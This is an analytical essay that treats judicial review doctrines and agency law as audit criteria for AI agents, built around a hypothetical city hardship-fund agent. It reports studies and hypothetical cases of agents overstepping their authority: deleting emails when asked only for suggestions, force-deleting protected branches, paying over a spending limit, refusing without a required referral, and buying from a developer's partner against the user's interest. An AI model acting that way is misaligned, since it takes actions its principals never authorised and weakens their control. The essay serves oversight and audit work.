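# Judicial review doctrines as criteria for auditing AI agents' decisions

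## What judges check when they review a delegated decision

Judicial review is the procedure by which a court checks whether someone who holds delegated power used it lawfully. Ministers, councils and government agencies make far more decisions than a legislature could, and judges have developed tests for catching abuses of power without remaking each decision. People now delegate decisions to AI systems too, such as software that screens applications or makes payments on someone's behalf. Auditors of these systems face a similar problem, because redoing all the work would defeat the point of delegating it, while checking only the results can miss a misuse of power. The judges' tests are therefore worth trying as audit criteria, though some carry over more easily than others.

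A legislature can decide that residents in trouble should get help with their bills, but it cannot read the applications, so it passes a statute that gives the choice, within limits, to someone who can. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that US federal agencies, which write rules, decide individual cases and bring enforcement actions, have only the powers that Congress has conferred on them. British lawyers also distinguish a duty, which requires its holder to act in a certain way, from a power, which leaves its holder a discretion, according to *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants. Even where the wording of a power looks open-ended, the holder must use it reasonably, for its intended purpose, and after considering the relevant factors.

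The *principal* is the person or body whose authority the decision-maker exercises. The *grant of authority* is the statute, contract, policy or instruction that sets out what the decision-maker may do and why.

### Review is different from appeal

In a judicial review, the court decides whether a decision was lawful, whereas in an appeal it decides whether the decision was right. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that a judge cannot quash a government decision merely because the judge would have decided differently or thinks the decision wrong. A public body that loses a case may be free to make the same decision again, provided that it does so lawfully, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*.

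Suppose a statute lets a council give grants for the repair of village halls. Two halls apply, but there is only money for one. The council reads both applications and the surveyor's reports, hears from both committees, and picks the hall that fewer people use because its roof is older. A court would very likely let the decision stand, even though many residents would call it a poor choice, because the council had the power to make the grant, treated both sides fairly, considered what it was required to consider, and reached a decision a reasonable council could reach. The next year, the council spends the same money on a food bank. The food bank may do more good than a roof repair, but the statute only covers village halls, so a court could set the grant aside as *ultra vires*, meaning outside the decision-maker's legal power.

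A dispute of the second kind reached the US Supreme Court in *Biden v. Nebraska*. The Department of Education had planned to cancel about $430 billion of student loans under a statute that let it "waive or modify" certain rules in an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court found that the plan went far beyond what those words could authorise. The Court did not base its decision on whether cancelling the debt was good policy.

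### Three heads and a statutory list

The best-known classification of the tests comes from a dispute about trade unions at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence service. Its staff had been free to join national unions since 1947, and management routinely consulted the unions about important changes to working conditions. In December 1983 the Prime Minister, who was also Minister for the Civil Service, ended union membership there without consulting anyone. The unions challenged the lack of consultation in court. They won before the first judge, lost on appeal, and lost again in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court (*In re the Council of the Civil Service Unions and others*, 1984). The judges accepted that staff would ordinarily have had a right to consultation, but held that national security outweighed it because the government feared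 that advance notice would trigger the disruption it wanted to prevent.

Lord Diplock, one of the five judges in the case, sorted the grounds of review into three categories. A *ground of review* is a recognised type of legal fault for which a court may set a decision aside.

*Illegality* means that the decision-maker misunderstood the law that regulates the power, or failed to give effect to it. *Irrationality* is much harder to prove. It applies to a decision so "outrageous in its defiance of logic" or of common morality that no sensible person who had thought about the question could have reached it. *Procedural impropriety* covers unfair treatment of the people affected and breaches of procedural rules in the instrument that grants the power, even if the breach caused no unfairness. Lord Diplock expected that courts might add further grounds, and he named one candidate, proportionality,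 which several European legal systems already applied.

He also argued for judicial restraint because policy decisions depend on competing considerations that courtroom evidence tends to leave out and that judges have no special training in weighing. An auditor with the agent's full files and some knowledge of the field might be better able than a judge to weigh them. But the other reason for restraint still applies, which is that the principal gave the choice to the agent.

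In the United States, the equivalent list is in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 706, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, requires courts to set aside agency action that has any of six faults, lettered (A) to (F). These faults roughly match Lord Diplock's heads, as follows.

| Lord Diplock's head | What the court asks | Nearest items in section 706 |
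|---|---|---|
| Illegality | Did the decision-maker understand the power and keep within it? | (B) contrary to constitutional right or power; (C) in excess of statutory authority; part of (A), "not in accordance with law" |
| Irrationality | Could a sensible decision-maker have reached this result? | The rest of (A): arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion |
| Procedural impropriety | Did the decision-maker follow the rules and treat people fairly? | (D) without observance of procedure required by law |
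| No separate head | Do the facts support the decision? | (E) unsupported by substantial evidence, mainly after a formal hearing; (F) unwarranted by the facts, where the court may try the facts afresh |

The correspondence is loosest at item (A), which covers more than the word "irrationality" suggests. In the leading *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court described an agency decision as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that ran against the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. An English lawyer would usually call the first of these illegality and the last irrationality. For an auditor, the label matters less than the underlying question, because checking whether a decision relied on a forbidden factor requires different evidence from checking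 whether its result is absurd.

How closely a court reviews a decision also depends on the question. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, US courts have decided for themselves what a statute means. They no longer give the agency's reading deference, which is the latitude a reviewer leaves to the decision-maker. The Congressional Research Service notes that where a statute does give an agency discretion, the court determines the limits of that discretion and then checks only that the agency acted reasonably within them.

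### What a court can do about a fault

The standard remedy in England and Wales is a quashing order. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025), the order sets the decision aside, normally as if it had never had legal force, and the court then generally sends the matter back for a fresh decision that follows the judgment. Under section 31 of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, the court can substitute its own decision only if the original came from a court or tribunal, the fault was an error of law, and only one decision was possible without the error. The court therefore could not substitute its own decision on a grant for a council's, because a council is not a court or tribunal.

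Courts can also make a mandatory order, which compels a public body to act; a prohibiting order, which stops it from doing something it has said it will do; or a declaration, which states what the law is. Nobody can enforce a declaration, but the courts expect public bodies to comply. Mandatory orders come closest to taking over the decision. *Remedies in Judicial Review* (Cornerstone Barristers, 2026) quotes the UK Supreme Court's observation in *Imam* that such an order "makes the court the primary actor", whereas a quashing order leaves the authority to exercise its own judgement again. US courts have a similar range of powers. Under section 706, they set aside unlawful action and can compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

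A court can find a fault and still refuse a remedy. English courts have discretion to do so, and the 1981 Act requires them to refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the fault, except for reasons of exceptional public interest. Section 706 requires only that courts take account of "prejudicial error". Both provisions concern *materiality*, or whether the fault could have changed the outcome.

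For claims begun since July 2022, an English court may also postpone the effect of a quashing order. The High Court did so in a 2023 case against Kent County Council, and explained that the power helps where conduct is unlawful but stopping it at once would cause real harm. The same difficulty could arise with a payments agent whose users need money that week. An auditor can make these orders only if the principal grants that power, but the basic responses still apply: undoing the decision, returning it for a fresh one, or recording that it broke the rules.

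### AI agents, and what ordinary tests of them miss

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, rather than only answering questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common kind for software work operates. A language model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. This loop repeats until the turn is complete. The agent's *trajectory* is the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and results on one task.

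Developers usually test agents by whether they finish the task or whether they cause harm. Both tests are sensible, but they can miss an agent that does something it had no authority to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent supplies the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some messages. Emily checks and finds that she has lost only promotional emails. The agent would pass both tests, even though Emily had asked only for suggestions.

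To measure this, the researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task they fixed in advance what would count as completion and which actions would fall outside the instruction, and they judged the two separately. They ran four models in 24 configurations, and agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 trajectories collected. On matched tasks the rate was 17.9% where the unauthorised action did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, so a check for direct harm alone would have missed every overstep in the second group. Because the researchers put pressures into the tasks and deliberately left the unauthorised route open, the figures are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in everyday use, but they are good evidence that completion, harm and authority need to be judged separately.

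Ji and colleagues found higher rates when they made instructions vague. Across 69 kinds of software operations task, agents touched the wrong target, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The researchers point out that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch (a separate version of a project's code, guarded against such changes) has "done the task" when judged by completion.

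Some newer tests do better. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent reached the goal and no protected outcome occurred, such as spending above the user's limit. This closes much of the gap for limits that a tester can list beforehand, but it doesn't check how the agent decided. An agent can stay within every listed limit and still commit faults that a reviewing judge would look for, such as choosing for a reason its principal would never accept or refusing someone without hearing them.

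### A running example: the hardship fund

In a hypothetical case, a city uses an AI agent to decide applications to a small hardship fund. The city's written policy is the agent's grant of authority. Under it, the agent may give up to £500 to a resident in "exceptional hardship", but must refer any refusal affecting a child to an official. The policy does not define exceptional hardship. The agent can read applications and council records, write to applicants, make payments and pass a case to an official.

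Suppose the agent pays £700 to a pensioner whose boiler has failed. The payment passes a completion test because the pensioner has heat and the case is closed, and it passes a harm test because no one was harmed. But it exceeds the agent's limit by £200. Or suppose the agent refuses a father's application and closes the file without a referral. Even if any official would have upheld the refusal, the agent had no authority to make that decision alone.

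Testers can measure compliance with the referral rule directly. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring escalation recall, the share of cases requiring a referral in which the system made one before acting. A system can score well by referring everything, which the same paper notes is safe but unusable. Some evidence links asking to better conduct. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of trajectories, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although this does not show that asking caused the difference.

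### The order of the audit

The British government gives its officials a checklist in roughly the order an auditor needs. The version in the Government Legal Department's guide, which comes from the Scottish Government, starts with the source, limits and purposes of the power, then covers procedure and fairness, and only later reasonableness. It is written for someone about to decide, so an auditor reviewing the decision afterwards has to start one step earlier, with the *record*, meaning everything the decision-maker considered, as preserved for a reviewer. If the city kept only the amounts paid, the auditor can't answer most of the later questions.

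The auditor checks authority next, because careful reasoning cannot make up for a lack of authority to make the £700 payment. The auditor then checks which factors the agent weighed in judging hardship and whether they served the fund's purpose. Next, the auditor checks whether the agent inquired enough about this applicant and judged the case individually. To assess fairness and reasons, the auditor then checks whether the applicant had a chance to respond and received the true explanation. Reasonableness comes after these checks because it is the loosest test and the one that most tempts a reviewer to retake the decision. Finally, the auditor decides which faults were material and what the city should do about them.

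## Where the standards bind AI decisions and where they can only be borrowed

Before applying any of these tests, the auditor has to find out whose power the agent is using. If the principal is a public body, as with the city's hardship fund, the tests are law and a court could enforce them. If the principal is a company or a private person, most of the tests have no legal force of their own, and the auditor borrows them as criteria for good decision-making. The private principal has to agree to them beforehand and may leave some out. An auditor can therefore tell the city that a refusal was probably unlawful, but would usually tell a shop only that its agent had failed a standard the shop had adopted.

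### Public bodies that automate

Public law still applies to a public body's decisions when it buys the software from a contractor. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes an Arkansas state department that used to send nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed. In 2016 it had a software company automate the assessment. The new system cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and a federal court barred the department from using it.

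Courts have reviewed automated decisions with their usual restraint. The US government's No-Fly List, which relies partly on automated data-matching, bars the people on it from flying. Thirteen US citizens sued, and in 2014 a federal court found that the government had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. But the court let the government design a better procedure itself.

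Calo and Citron draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. The usual American justification for letting Congress delegate power to agencies is that they have expertise and flexibility that a legislature lacks. An agency whose officials cannot explain or adjust their own software has given up both. Calo and Citron argue that better notices and hearings would not fix this, and that Congress would have as much reason to hire the software company directly as to delegate to the agency.

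This is a serious objection to using an agent at all, but a weaker one to the tests. The auditor of a public body should ask for evidence that the agent is competent at the kind of decision it makes. Courts give agencies latitude partly because they assume that someone there understands the subject, so the auditor should allow less latitude if nobody does. Calo and Citron's evidence also comes from lawsuits, which they accept probably show the worst cases, and from software that left little room for individual circumstances. An agent built on a language model can at least read an amputee's letter, and an auditor can check whether it took the letter into account. Calo and Citron still want agencies to adopt technology, but only where it strengthens the case for giving them power.

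The argument mostly does not apply to private principals. A shop, for example, does not have to justify letting software handle its refunds to voters or under a constitution.

### Why borrow the tests for a private agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide on refunds. No statute created the agent's power, and no one voted on the refund policy. But the shop's managers, like a reviewing court, may have less information about each decision than the agent that made it.

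Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, builds on this similarity. The paper is about letting AI systems help to govern AI, and it takes five lessons from the way Congress and the US courts oversee agencies that know more than they do and sometimes drift from their purpose:

- Overseers can give an expert body real power without losing control of it.
- They should delegate for specific purposes, under a guiding principle, and keep some of the most important choices for themselves.
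- Overseers who cannot judge the substance of a decision can still check the process, such as whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons instead of inventing some afterwards.
- Affected people should have a say, partly because they often know things that the decision-maker does not.
- It is not always a mistake to rely on someone more expert.

The point about process matters most to an auditor, and the point about public participation carries over least. Participation makes sense for rules that govern everyone. A shop doesn't need a public consultation on its returns policy, though the customer in a particular dispute may well have something to add. Caputo does apply the lessons to private companies in places. For example, AI companies already decide how to divide computing power among their users, and they may need fair procedures for this if access becomes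 essential to ordinary life. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves the rules for delegation to later work.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader version of the idea in its survey of research on building AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. One branch of this research uses legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for problems of trust and control. The paper's examples of this branch come from private law, such as the duties of employees and the information rights of shareholders, but its discussion of the duty to give reasons draws on administrative law. Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents in real time, and that the law relies on it for corporations and trustees as well as for government agencies. At least one of the tests therefore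 also applies outside government.

The two papers differ on how far overseers can trust an AI system's reasons. Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning could eventually give more assurance than anyone has about human officials. Kolt and colleagues warn that these techniques are often unreliable and fail to capture why a system produced an output. For now, the borrowed tests will work best where the auditor can check something besides the agent's own explanation, such as which documents it opened.

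### Braganza and the objection from democracy

One objection to borrowing the tests is that they exist to protect democratic authority. Parliament gives a minister a power for a public purpose, and judges hold the minister to that purpose. A shop's refund agent has no power from Parliament, so there is no democratic authority to protect. In *Resisting Judicial Review of Discretionary Contractual Powers*, Morgan makes a related complaint that judges review decisions made under commercial contracts even though the people who drafted the contracts never expressly gave the courts that job. Morgan wants to slow and reverse the practice.

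The leading case on the other side is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared in the mid-North Atlantic on 11 May 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", his death resulted from his own wilful act. BP set up an inquiry to see whether it could improve its systems. The inquiry team listed six factors that pointed to suicide and concluded that he had most likely jumped overboard. A general manager, Mr Sullivan, relied on the team's report, made no inquiries of his own, and decided that BP did not have to pay the widow.

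Mrs Braganza won in the High Court, lost in the Court of Appeal, and won in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two. All five Supreme Court judges agreed that when a contract lets one party make decisions that affect both, courts should review those decisions much as they review a public body's. The court held that the contract contained an unwritten term requiring BP to decide rationally, in good faith and consistently with the contract's purpose. As in judicial review, judges would examine both the process and the result but would not make the decision themselves. They were concerned that a party with a conflict of interest might abuse its power, especially when it is much stronger than the other side.

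The majority found fault with BP's process. Suicide is inherently improbable, so Mr Sullivan should have required cogent evidence before finding it. Instead he accepted a report written for a different purpose, and he did not weigh its six factors against other evidence, such as Mr Braganza's normal behaviour just before he disappeared. BP could also have said that it could not form an opinion. A refund agent would make a similar mistake if it rejected a customer's claim because another system, built to spot stolen cards, had flagged the account. The two dissenting judges applied the same test but thought that BP had enough evidence, so careful auditors could also apply the same test and reach different results.

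This reasoning does not depend on Parliament, so the objection from democracy narrows the case for borrowing but doesn't defeat it. Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law*, explains that an official may never use a discretion for personal benefit, because the power exists to serve the public, whereas a bank with a contractual power to change its interest rate may consider its own finances. Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment in *Braganza*, thought that the law might well expect less of most contracting parties than of the modern state. Varuhas also treats it as an open question whether contract law will adopt newer grounds of review, such as proportionality and legitimate expectation, which protects people who relied on a public body's promise or settled practice.

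### How later judges limited Braganza

English judges have since kept the duty narrow, at least between large businesses. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes several limits. The duty does not apply where the contract gives a party an absolute right rather than a choice that requires some assessment. In *UBS v Rose Capital Ventures* (2018), for example, a bank could demand repayment of a loan on three months' notice without meeting the *Braganza* standard. Nor does the duty apply where the contractual right depends on a fact that the court can decide. In *Shurbanova v Forex* (2017), a trading firm could revoke transactions if there had been abusive trading, and the judge asked only whether there had been.

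Even where a party has discretion, judges have sometimes refused to examine how it reached its decision. One court thought such scrutiny inappropriate in a dispute over a $250 million financing deal between an oil company and an investment bank. In another case, a judge feared that it would encourage challenges and undermine speed and certainty. More recently, judges have been more willing to examine the process. They have also confirmed that a party can usually put its own commercial interests first, although a bank cannot use its power to demand a property valuation for a purpose unrelated to those interests.

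Courts are still deciding which contractual decisions must meet these standards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Banking Litigation Notes* reported in June 2024 that the High Court had applied a duty of rationality to margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. But Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty?* (2026) reports that in *CIT v SpiceJet* (2026) the Commercial Court declined to read the duty into agreements the parties had made to resolve earlier payment problems.

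The limits tell an auditor which parts of the shop's terms to treat differently:

- If the terms promise a refund for any faulty item, whether a kettle was faulty is a question of fact, and the auditor should check whether the agent got it right.
- If the shop can refuse a return when "in its opinion" the customer caused the damage, it is in much the same position as BP, and the *Braganza* tests may have legal force.
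- If the shop can close any account on 30 days' notice, a court applying *Braganza* would probably not ask why it did so, though consumer law may add duties of its own.

The shop might still want to know whether its agent is closing accounts for bad reasons. The judges who refused to examine process worried about encouraging litigation. That worry matters less when the shop commissions its own audit, because the audit gives customers no new right to sue.

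### Agency law already covers some of this

Private law has its own rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out the main duties in US agency law. A human agent must stay within the authority given, follow lawful instructions, interpret them reasonably, and in some circumstances ask the principal what they mean. The agent must also disclose material facts and act loyally, which rules out personally profiting from the principal's transactions or using the principal's confidential information for other purposes. These duties may make judicial review seem unnecessary.

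For authority and loyalty, that is largely right, and an auditor could take those tests straight from agency law. But an agent owes these duties to the principal. The refund agent could reject every complaint unread and still be loyal to a shop that only wanted to save money. Judges developed the duty to hear people in order to protect the people a decision affects. An auditor who applies agency law to software is also borrowing, because only people and bodies that can hold legal rights and duties can be agents under that law, and AI systems currently cannot hold them.

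Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing an agent's duties will work on AI agents, because AI agents do not by default care about money or reputation and often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. The judicial review tests still work fairly well in these conditions, since most of them can expose a bad decision without proof of a bad motive. Kolt's doubts about monitoring are harder to answer. AI agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and AI monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch. Auditors will therefore often have to work from samples.

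### What software design can do instead

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent, and they warn that companies will use the comparison to avoid responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline tried something similar by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

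Desai and Riedl draw a list of harms from agency law and look for engineering that avoids them. Much of this engineering already exists. Programs normally send each other requests through an interface that accepts requests in a set form and rejects the rest. The company that runs the interface can require a login and a valid means of payment, and can limit how often an agent uses it. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls may bind an AI agent more tightly than the law binds a human agent.

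Desai and Riedl are right about limits that someone can write down exactly. A payment system that rejected anything over £500 would have stopped the hardship fund's £700 payment, which is better than discovering the payment in an audit. But that system could not check whether the agent had understood "exceptional hardship". Some agents also operate a computer through its screen or command line, as a person would. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this gets around some of the barriers, though logins remain an obstacle.

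Desai and Riedl give an example of a fault that design can miss. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because the agent's developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase is within budget, and an interface would have no basis for blocking it. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal, as well as helpful, harmless and honest. A reviewing judge would recognise the fault as the use of a power for an improper purpose. An auditor would need to compare prices or know about the deal to find it.

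### Which tests carry over

The ratings below are for an agent acting for a company or a private person. They are judgements about what makes sense in an audit, because *Braganza* is an English contract case and covers only some of the tests.

| Test | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Acting within authority | Fully | Every agent has some grant of authority, even if it is a single instruction, and agency law already has this duty. |
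| Proper purpose | Fully | *Braganza* requires it, but the purpose may be the principal's own profit. |
| Relevant considerations | Partly | *Braganza* applied this test to an employer, but judges are more cautious about commercial deals, and a short instruction may not say which factors count. |
| Adequate inquiry and evidence | Partly | A serious or improbable finding needs strong evidence, but many everyday tasks do not justify much investigation. |
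| No fettering (applying a fixed rule where the grant calls for judgement) | Partly | A company may choose fixed rules for its own agent, so the test applies only where it asked for judgement. |
| Procedural fairness (notice, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker) | Partly | It matters when the agent decides about someone else, but a private agent may favour its principal's interests. |
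| True reasons | Partly | The principal needs them to oversee the agent, but outsiders often have no right to them. |
| Legitimate expectation | Partly | Varuhas sees a possible place for it in employment contracts, but private law has its own rules on promises. |
| Reasonableness | Fully | All five judges in *Braganza* accepted it, though it remains a loose standard. |
| Proportionality (whether the aim justifies the harm to a right or interest) | Partly | Its place in contract law is unsettled, so the principal would have to adopt it. |
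| Public consultation on general rules | Not at all | It gives citizens a say in how officials govern them, and a private principal does not govern. |
| Deference | Partly | The principal chose to delegate, but the auditor needs evidence of the agent's expertise before allowing latitude for it. |
| Materiality | Fully | Whether a fault could have changed the outcome does not depend on who the principal is. |

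## What record of the agent's work a reviewer needs

An auditor cannot apply any of these tests without knowing what the agent saw and did before it decided. US judges need the same information about an agency's decision, and section 706 requires them to review the "whole record".

### The whole record, with nothing added later

The statute does not define the phrase. *United Boatmen et al v. Locke et al* (2010), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, defines it as all the documents and materials that the agency directly or indirectly considered in reaching its decision. According to *Expanding the Administrative Record in Administrative Procedure Act Litigation*, "indirectly" includes documents that subordinates relied on. An AI agent can also have subordinates. If the hardship agent passes a 60-page application to a second agent and reads only the summary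 that comes back, the record should contain both the full application and the summary. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the summary left out an eviction notice.

Lawyers disagree about how much the record must include. Gavoor (2018) describes a judge who gave the government ten days to add emails, notes, memoranda and media items, including whatever anyone advising a cabinet secretary on the decision had considered. A narrower approach includes only what the decision-maker personally considered and excludes most internal documents. Agencies also differ. PEER, an advocacy group, quotes guidance from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration under which the record includes evidence against the agency's position. The broader approach suits an AI agent better because one reason for the narrower one, letting officials give frank advice in private, does not apply to software.

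The record also has to date from the time of the decision. A federal court order published by Turtle Talk (2020) repeats the rule that a court should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had when it decided. A record assembled after a complaint is suspect because the person assembling it knows what the complaint is, and can choose helpful documents, leave out unhelpful ones, and add reasons that nobody had thought of at the time.

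Courts nevertheless let agencies compile their own records and presume that they do so properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Some judges want more assurance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* recounts an order for a certificate, based on personal knowledge, that the record was "true, correct, and complete". Courts may also look outside the record if the agency acted in bad faith. The parties disputed the record in the US lawsuit about humanities grants that government staff had screened with ChatGPT.

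An auditor of an AI agent has less reason to presume anything, because software can save each step as it happens. If the city asks the agent a month later why it refused someone, the answer does not belong in the record, because the model will generate a new explanation from whatever the city shows it that day.

The log should include what was available to the agent, such as search results it never opened, as well as what it considered. Otherwise, a reviewer could not see what the agent should have considered but didn't.

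### Four stages of record-keeping

A log of one decision may not show the source of a fault. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions they made in designing it. They take from English administrative law the idea that decision-making is a process that starts before the decision and continues after it. They argue that a reviewer should look at the whole process in both the public and private sectors, but not that private companies should meet public-law standards. They divide the process into four stages.

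*Commissioning* covers everything that brings the system into existence. The organisation records what the system is for, why it needs the system, and which process the system will replace. It keeps the board minutes and consultants' reports that discuss the system, its contracts with suppliers, and any assessment of the system's likely effects, along with the changes that followed the assessment. For the hardship fund, these papers might show whether the city wanted to help people faster or to spend less.

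*Model building* covers the developers' choices. They record where the data came from, how they handled gaps in it, and what they used in place of things they could not measure, such as grades for a student's success. They log the settings and the training methods they tried, including those they dropped, in enough detail for someone to partly rebuild the model. They also record how they defined success in testing, because the definition can decide the result. Critics called a US model for predicting reoffending biased because, among people who committed no further crimes, it had rated black defendants medium or high risk at over twice the rate for white defendants. Its developers called it fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, no model could meet both definitions of fairness.

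*Decision-making* covers the system in use. The organisation keeps its operating procedures and details of staff training. For each decision, it logs the inputs and outputs, the version and settings, the times, anything unusual, and what people typed in or saw on the screen. Afterwards, it records how it told the person about the decision, what the decision led to, and any later quality checks. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to log what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from the written procedures.

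*Investigation* covers the reviews themselves. The organisation records why and how each audit took place, what it found and what changed as a result. If the organisation discloses any records, it notes what it released, to whom, when and on what legal basis.

This framework only partly fits an AI agent, because it mainly covers machine-learning models that produce a decision, or information for a person who decides. The hardship agent might make thirty tool calls before it reaches a decision, so the log of each use has to include the full trajectory. The city will have less to record about model building, because it did not train the language model and the company that did is unlikely to hand over its training records. The city can at least follow the advice of Cobbe and colleagues to secure a right to audit its suppliers.

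### Keeping track of a system that changes

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes three proposals that would make similar records compulsory for US federal agencies and attach legal consequences to them.

The *Model and System Dossier* would become part of the administrative record whenever an agency relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would describe what the system does and how much of the decision it makes, including whether the officials who review its output ever use their discretion. It would also cover the data, measured performance for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it, the explanations it can produce, the officials responsible, and any limits the vendor places on access. A change log would list each update and the reason for it. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a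 far fuller dossier than one that sorts the post. People could challenge a decision by pointing to a deficiency in the dossier, such as a known fault the agency had ignored.

The second proposal covers model updates, which can change who gets a grant even when the policy stays the same. Caputo argues that the agency has then amended its rule in practice, and should have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. These duties would apply only to what Caputo calls "material" changes. To identify them, the agency would look at whether the update changed the approval rate, the factors that drive decisions, the results for particular groups, or the basic design of the model. Courts use "material" differently, to ask whether a fault could have changed the outcome.

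The city could apply this with little effort by keeping 200 past applications and running them through each new version of the agent. If the old version approved 120 and the new one approves 90, the city should find out why before the new version decides any real cases, even if each of the 30 extra refusals looks defensible by itself.

The third proposal is *deference to audit*. Courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and an independent body had verified this. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each AI output, because an agency can give a plausible explanation of an output without knowing what produced it.

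This is a sensible reason to give an agent latitude, but only on technical questions. Good test results might justify trusting the hardship agent to read bank statements accurately, but they are not evidence that it had authority to refuse a particular father without a referral. The auditor needs the log of his case to check that.

### What to log for one hardship decision

Suppose the father asked for £380 to replace a broken cooker, and the agent refused. The table gives the entries the city should have kept, though the details are invented.

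| What to log | Entry in the father's case | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and their version | Fund policy, version 3; the contractor's standing instructions to the agent, version 12; a team leader's note: "go easy on spending until April" | Which rules applied that day, and whether anyone added to them |
| Model version and settings | The model's exact release, and the setting that controls how much its answers vary | Whether a recent update might explain the result |
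| Documents retrieved | The application, which mentions a daughter; the council tax record; two of three bank statements | What the agent had in front of it |
| Tool calls and results | 14:02, record search finds £310 of arrears; 14:03, third bank statement fails to open; 14:06, agent enters refusal and closes the file | What the agent did, in what order, and what it skipped |
| Messages to and from people and other agents | A screening agent reports a "possible duplicate" application; the hardship agent sends the father a refusal letter | Who influenced the decision, and whether the father had a chance to respond |
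| Human approvals | None | Whether an official made the decisions reserved for officials |
| What the reviewer has not seen | The third bank statement; the data behind the duplicate warning, which the contractor withheld | How far to trust the other entries |

The auditor can quickly find the main fault, which the refusal letter alone would not have revealed. The application mentions a child, but the agent closed the file without making a referral, and no official approved the refusal. The log also shows that the agent decided without the third bank statement and may have acted on the team leader's note or the duplicate warning, so the auditor can investigate these too.

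The agent's instructions belong in the record even if they look like technical configuration. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that a US agency using a language model to write rules must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. They base this on older cases in which courts made agencies explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models. They call their analysis provisional, but the same logic applies to a city that uses a language model to judge hardship.

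The record also needs a separate entry for the agent's permission to use a tool. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for agents can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The payment system's log might show that the hardship agent had a valid login when it paid the pensioner £700, but the auditor would still need the policy to know that the limit was £500.

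When an official approves a recommendation, the log should include how long they had the file open, because an approval that took four seconds is weak evidence that a person made the decision. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, or who never overrule the system.

### Defensive paperwork

People who expect a lawsuit tend to write for the judge. Caputo's example is the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number in it took three years, involved 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks only for a "concise general statement". An AI agent could easily make this problem worse by writing a preamble like that for every £50 grant.

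This is a good reason not to ask the agent for long justifications addressed to the auditor. It is a weaker objection to logging documents and tool calls, because the surrounding software can save those automatically, without the agent writing the record. If the agent writes out its reasoning as it works, the city should keep that text too, though it may not give the agent's true reasons.

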